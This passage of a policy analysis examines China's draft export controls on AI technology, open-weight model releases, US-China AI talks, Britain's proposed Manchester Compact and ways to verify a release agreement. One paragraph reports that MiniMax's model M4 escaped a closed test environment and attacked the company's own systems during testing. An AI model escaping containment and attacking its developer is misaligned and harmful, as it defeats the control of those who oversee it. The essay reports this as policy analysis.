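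A biological threat might have more effect. Webster thinks even a laboratory demonstration that a model could help someone develop a new pathogen might persuade leaders to act. They could stop the most advanced releases, or they could require developers to filter their training data or strengthen refusals. For published weights, filtering is more promising than strengthening refusals, although attackers have so far been able to undo it.

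Chinese officials may also be relying on their country's models being slightly behind American ones. If a new capability causes trouble, it will probably do so first in an American model, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. This strategy is sensible for dangers that show up in ordinary use but works less well for misuse, because the provider of a closed model may block the harmful requests. Chinese officials would then see no disaster and might conclude that the capability was safe to publish without those controls.

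### From the July talks to the October proposal

In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a 21 July Financial Times report that the ministry was also consulting chip companies.

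Leaders of Chinese labs nevertheless said that month that they felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The government may only have been asking for their views, or the leaders may not have wanted to worry foreign customers.

Chinese legal scholars had already proposed limits on releasing open models. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of rules. Developers would register basic open models, submit frontier ones to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle not release those that bear on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar publication of any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the condition about vulnerabilities would cover nearly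 every good programming model.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. According to Xie and Huang's article for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of these technologies, including AI-driven generation of malicious code. Exporters would need a licence for the other 26, which include AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities.

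Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the formalities for open release and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, but Chinese reports describe a registration. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). If officials could register a model before its release, they probably weren't waiting for tests of the finished version.

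As far as the public record to early December shows, the proposed list is still a draft, so its bans and licences are not yet in force. Public comments closed on 15 November. But the ministries introduced an interim measure along with the draft, and that measure is in force. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), it requires companies to register certain exports in advance until the final list is ready.

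### Offering a service and transferring technology

The draft depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese company that answers a foreign customer's questions from its own servers is selling a service, and the model stays where it is. If the company gives the customer a copy to run, it transfers the technology. The ministry's explanation, as Xie and Huang report it, leads to these results for a model that contains restricted technology:

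| How people abroad use the model | Treatment under the draft | Who can monitor use |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | No export licence | The Chinese provider |
| Through the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | The Chinese provider |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export licence | The customer |
| In a small version on a user's device | No export licence | The user |
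| By downloading published weights | Automatic licence | Whoever runs the copy |

The ministry says it will issue automatic licences almost as soon as companies apply. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers.

In the first two cases the developer keeps the weights, so it can still monitor users and close accounts. Exempting those services makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse. It is harder to see why a bank that wants one private copy might need an ordinary licence when a laboratory that releases its weights to everyone gets an automatic one.

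### Is the proposal about misuse or competition?

The ministry's first reason is misuse. It warns that attackers could use malicious-code technology against China's critical infrastructure, and that non-state groups or malicious organisations might obtain it. The biomedical additions include technology for work on pathogens. Western governments worry about much the same dangers.

But much of the list, such as methods for making solar cells, has little to do with misuse. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it also includes design techniques for stacked AI chips, and cites Chinese analysts who want to prevent the loss of core technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as an attempt to protect tools that Beijing considers vital to competing with Washington.

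The proposal seems to have both aims, but its treatment of open weights fits competition better. China would protect the methods and equipment that produce its models while letting the finished models spread. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that the same CCTV-linked account said companies could continue commercialising their products "as usual". According to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), the account also observed that the ministry had explained what it wouldn't control in more detail than what it would.

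The ban on malicious-code technology could still greatly affect open releases, depending on its scope. If it covers only tools built for crime, it will not affect Kimi and GLM. If it covers any model able to write working malicious code, it could stop most advanced open releases, because an automatic licence does not permit a prohibited export. The published explanation doesn't make the scope clear, so Beijing could tighten the policy later by reading the same words more broadly.

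For now, developers are setting the stricter limits themselves. The state-run Global Times reported on 8 December that MiniMax and DeepSeek were delaying the release of their frontier models' weights (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax also removed some capabilities from the public version of its new model, M4, and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China.

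MiniMax had good reason to be careful. In its tests, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly known break. It also escaped a closed test environment and attacked the company's own systems. Many published schemes are never used, so these breaks may be less serious than the discoveries Anthropic and OpenAI had announced three days earlier. But the case shows that a developer of open-weight models has already built a model with a related ability, and that China can restrict a capability without closing the whole model. Foreign defenders won't benefit from the restricted version, since MiniMax is sharing it only within China.

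### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi visited Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the discussion their first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

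The announcements place no duties on developers of open-weight models, so neither side has a commitment about releases to verify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that their stated subject is AI's risks and benefits in general. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs.

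The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company traced an attack to a Chinese open model, the developer might help identify the version or explain how the model behaves. Warnings before a release would be more useful. If a Chinese laboratory found that its model could break a widely used cipher, it could delay releasing the weights while both governments told the organisations that rely on the cipher. But each side would have to reveal discoveries that its own intelligence agencies might want to exploit, so neither could be sure that the other was reporting everything.

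### The Manchester Compact

Britain has a more ambitious plan for its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states the plan's main principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for people to be able to intervene, developers to report incidents, and independent parties to check safety, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

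The first of these principles could be read in at least two ways for open-weight models. Anyone who runs a private copy can switch it off, so a government could claim that every open model already complies. But if the principle means that a responsible company or public authority must be able to intervene, no model with published weights complies. Britain would have to choose between these readings, and would probably lose China's support if it chose the stricter one.

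Incident reporting would only partly help, since a developer can't report misuse that it can't see. The developer could report what it found in its own tests, and hosting companies and victims could report misuse. Independent checks are the most useful of the three because an evaluator can run them before the weights are public. These checks would need to include adversarial fine-tuning.

The G20 has no inspectors and generally works through political commitments. Members could ask for published test results and let national testing institutes repeat the tests, but an institute that only receives a model on release day can't prevent a mistake. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also intends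 to seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, so it will be asking other countries for commitments that it hasn't yet put into law.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China already has its own international AI organisation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and to help developing countries catch up. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to lend to developing countries, but with access to models instead of loans.

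The aims reported so far include no test that a model must pass before release and no inspection system. Membership may speed up the spread of models, because the October draft promises easier exports for cooperation among members. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards.

Beijing could use this influence to improve safety. The organisation could require a standard evaluation for every model that members share, and member governments could refuse to use models that haven't been evaluated. The organisation's staff could check compliance by repeating the evaluation on the public weights. But a country that depended on Chinese models might be reluctant to report a bad result, and an evaluation that starts after a model is published can protect only those who adopt the model later.

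### How governments could check an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to block the release of model weights above some level of danger, each could easily see what the other's companies had published, but by then it would be too late to do anything about a dangerous model. A workable agreement would therefore have to require checks before release.

For example, testers from both countries could examine each frontier model at a secure site run by the developer, on hardware that can't send copies out. They could record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string of characters computed from the files that would almost certainly change if the files did. When the developer published the model, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the testers had approved that version.

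Pre-release inspections by foreign testers should be easier to arrange for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that plans to publish its weights in a month loses little by showing them to foreign testers now, while OpenAI or Anthropic would be exposing its most valuable asset to a rival government. Inspections are harder to arrange if a model might fail the tests, because foreign testers would then have had access to a model that nobody is supposed to release.

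The testers would also have to agree on what counts as failure. Detailed cyber and biological tests can reveal attack methods, which is why the American ones are classified. If each country ran secret tests and announced only the results, either could fail a competitor's model for commercial reasons. Chinese commentators already suspect Americans of this. Ma quotes an academic who accuses those who stress the dangers of Chinese open models of using safety as a tool. A small group of cleared experts from both sides could review disputed results, but setting one up would take a good deal of trust.

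Neither government could rule out secret training or a private transfer to a friendly state, but neither would need to, because the agreement would aim to keep dangerous weights away from the public. It is more realistic than a pause in development because both governments could keep the capability themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreeing not to pass on nuclear weapons while they continued to build their own.

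The bargain would still be uneven because the strongest American models are mostly closed, so a limit on publishing would hurt Chinese companies more. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or early warning of vulnerabilities that American models find. Access to chips would help Chinese developers build stronger models, which Washington has so far been trying to prevent.

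### Could two governments hold the line?

They could probably hold it for a while. The leading open and closed models in the AISI tests all came from American or Chinese developers. The United States also has influence over the supply of advanced chips that developers elsewhere need. An agreement between the two would delay the release of a dangerous capability until somebody outside it caught up. If Chinese open-weight models trail the closed frontier by L months and the best developer elsewhere trails it by M months, the delay is

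M − L.

If Chinese developers are five months behind and a third country's best developer is, for example, 14 months behind, the agreement would give defenders nine more months. That would be very valuable in cybersecurity, where the lag measured by AISI gives defenders only four to seven months. It would help less in biology, where new defences can take years.

The delay could shrink quickly, because there are several other possible producers:

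- **France.** Mistral trains its own models and has published many of them.
- **The United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Canada.** Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, LG and Cohere have all published the weights of models they trained.
- **Governments building national models.** Singapore has built one on Qwen, and some other government-backed teams have trained theirs from scratch.
- **Companies inside the two countries.** Some of the American companies that signed July's letter in defence of open weights might challenge a ban in court, and a start-up could move abroad.

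Nobody on this list outside the United States and China has shown an open model that matches Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests, but an agreement between those two countries would create an opportunity for the others. Customers who wanted the strongest private model would have to look elsewhere, and investors might pay a third-country developer to build it. France, South Korea and Canada would take part in any G20 talks, but the Emirates and Singapore are not members. A two-country agreement would therefore need to attract other countries fairly soon, perhaps by offering them access to hosted models and help with defence if they accepted the same tests.

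Weights that are already public are a more immediate problem. No agreement would recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, and developers everywhere could keep training it further even if Moonshot stopped publishing. The limit would then depend on how much ability people could add to the last open models, as well as on who could train new ones. Testers could estimate how much could be added by trying to improve those models themselves, then set the limit with the results in mind.

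An agreement could collapse within a day if someone stole a withheld model's weights and published them. The more dangerous the model, the more a thief would gain from it, and the thief could post it anonymously. Ancestry tests might identify the laboratory that trained the model, but not whether a hacker, an employee or a government had leaked it. The other side might then accuse the laboratory's government of cheating when it had only failed to protect a company. The two sides would need to set security standards for the laboratories and use the incident channel to report a theft before the weights appeared online.
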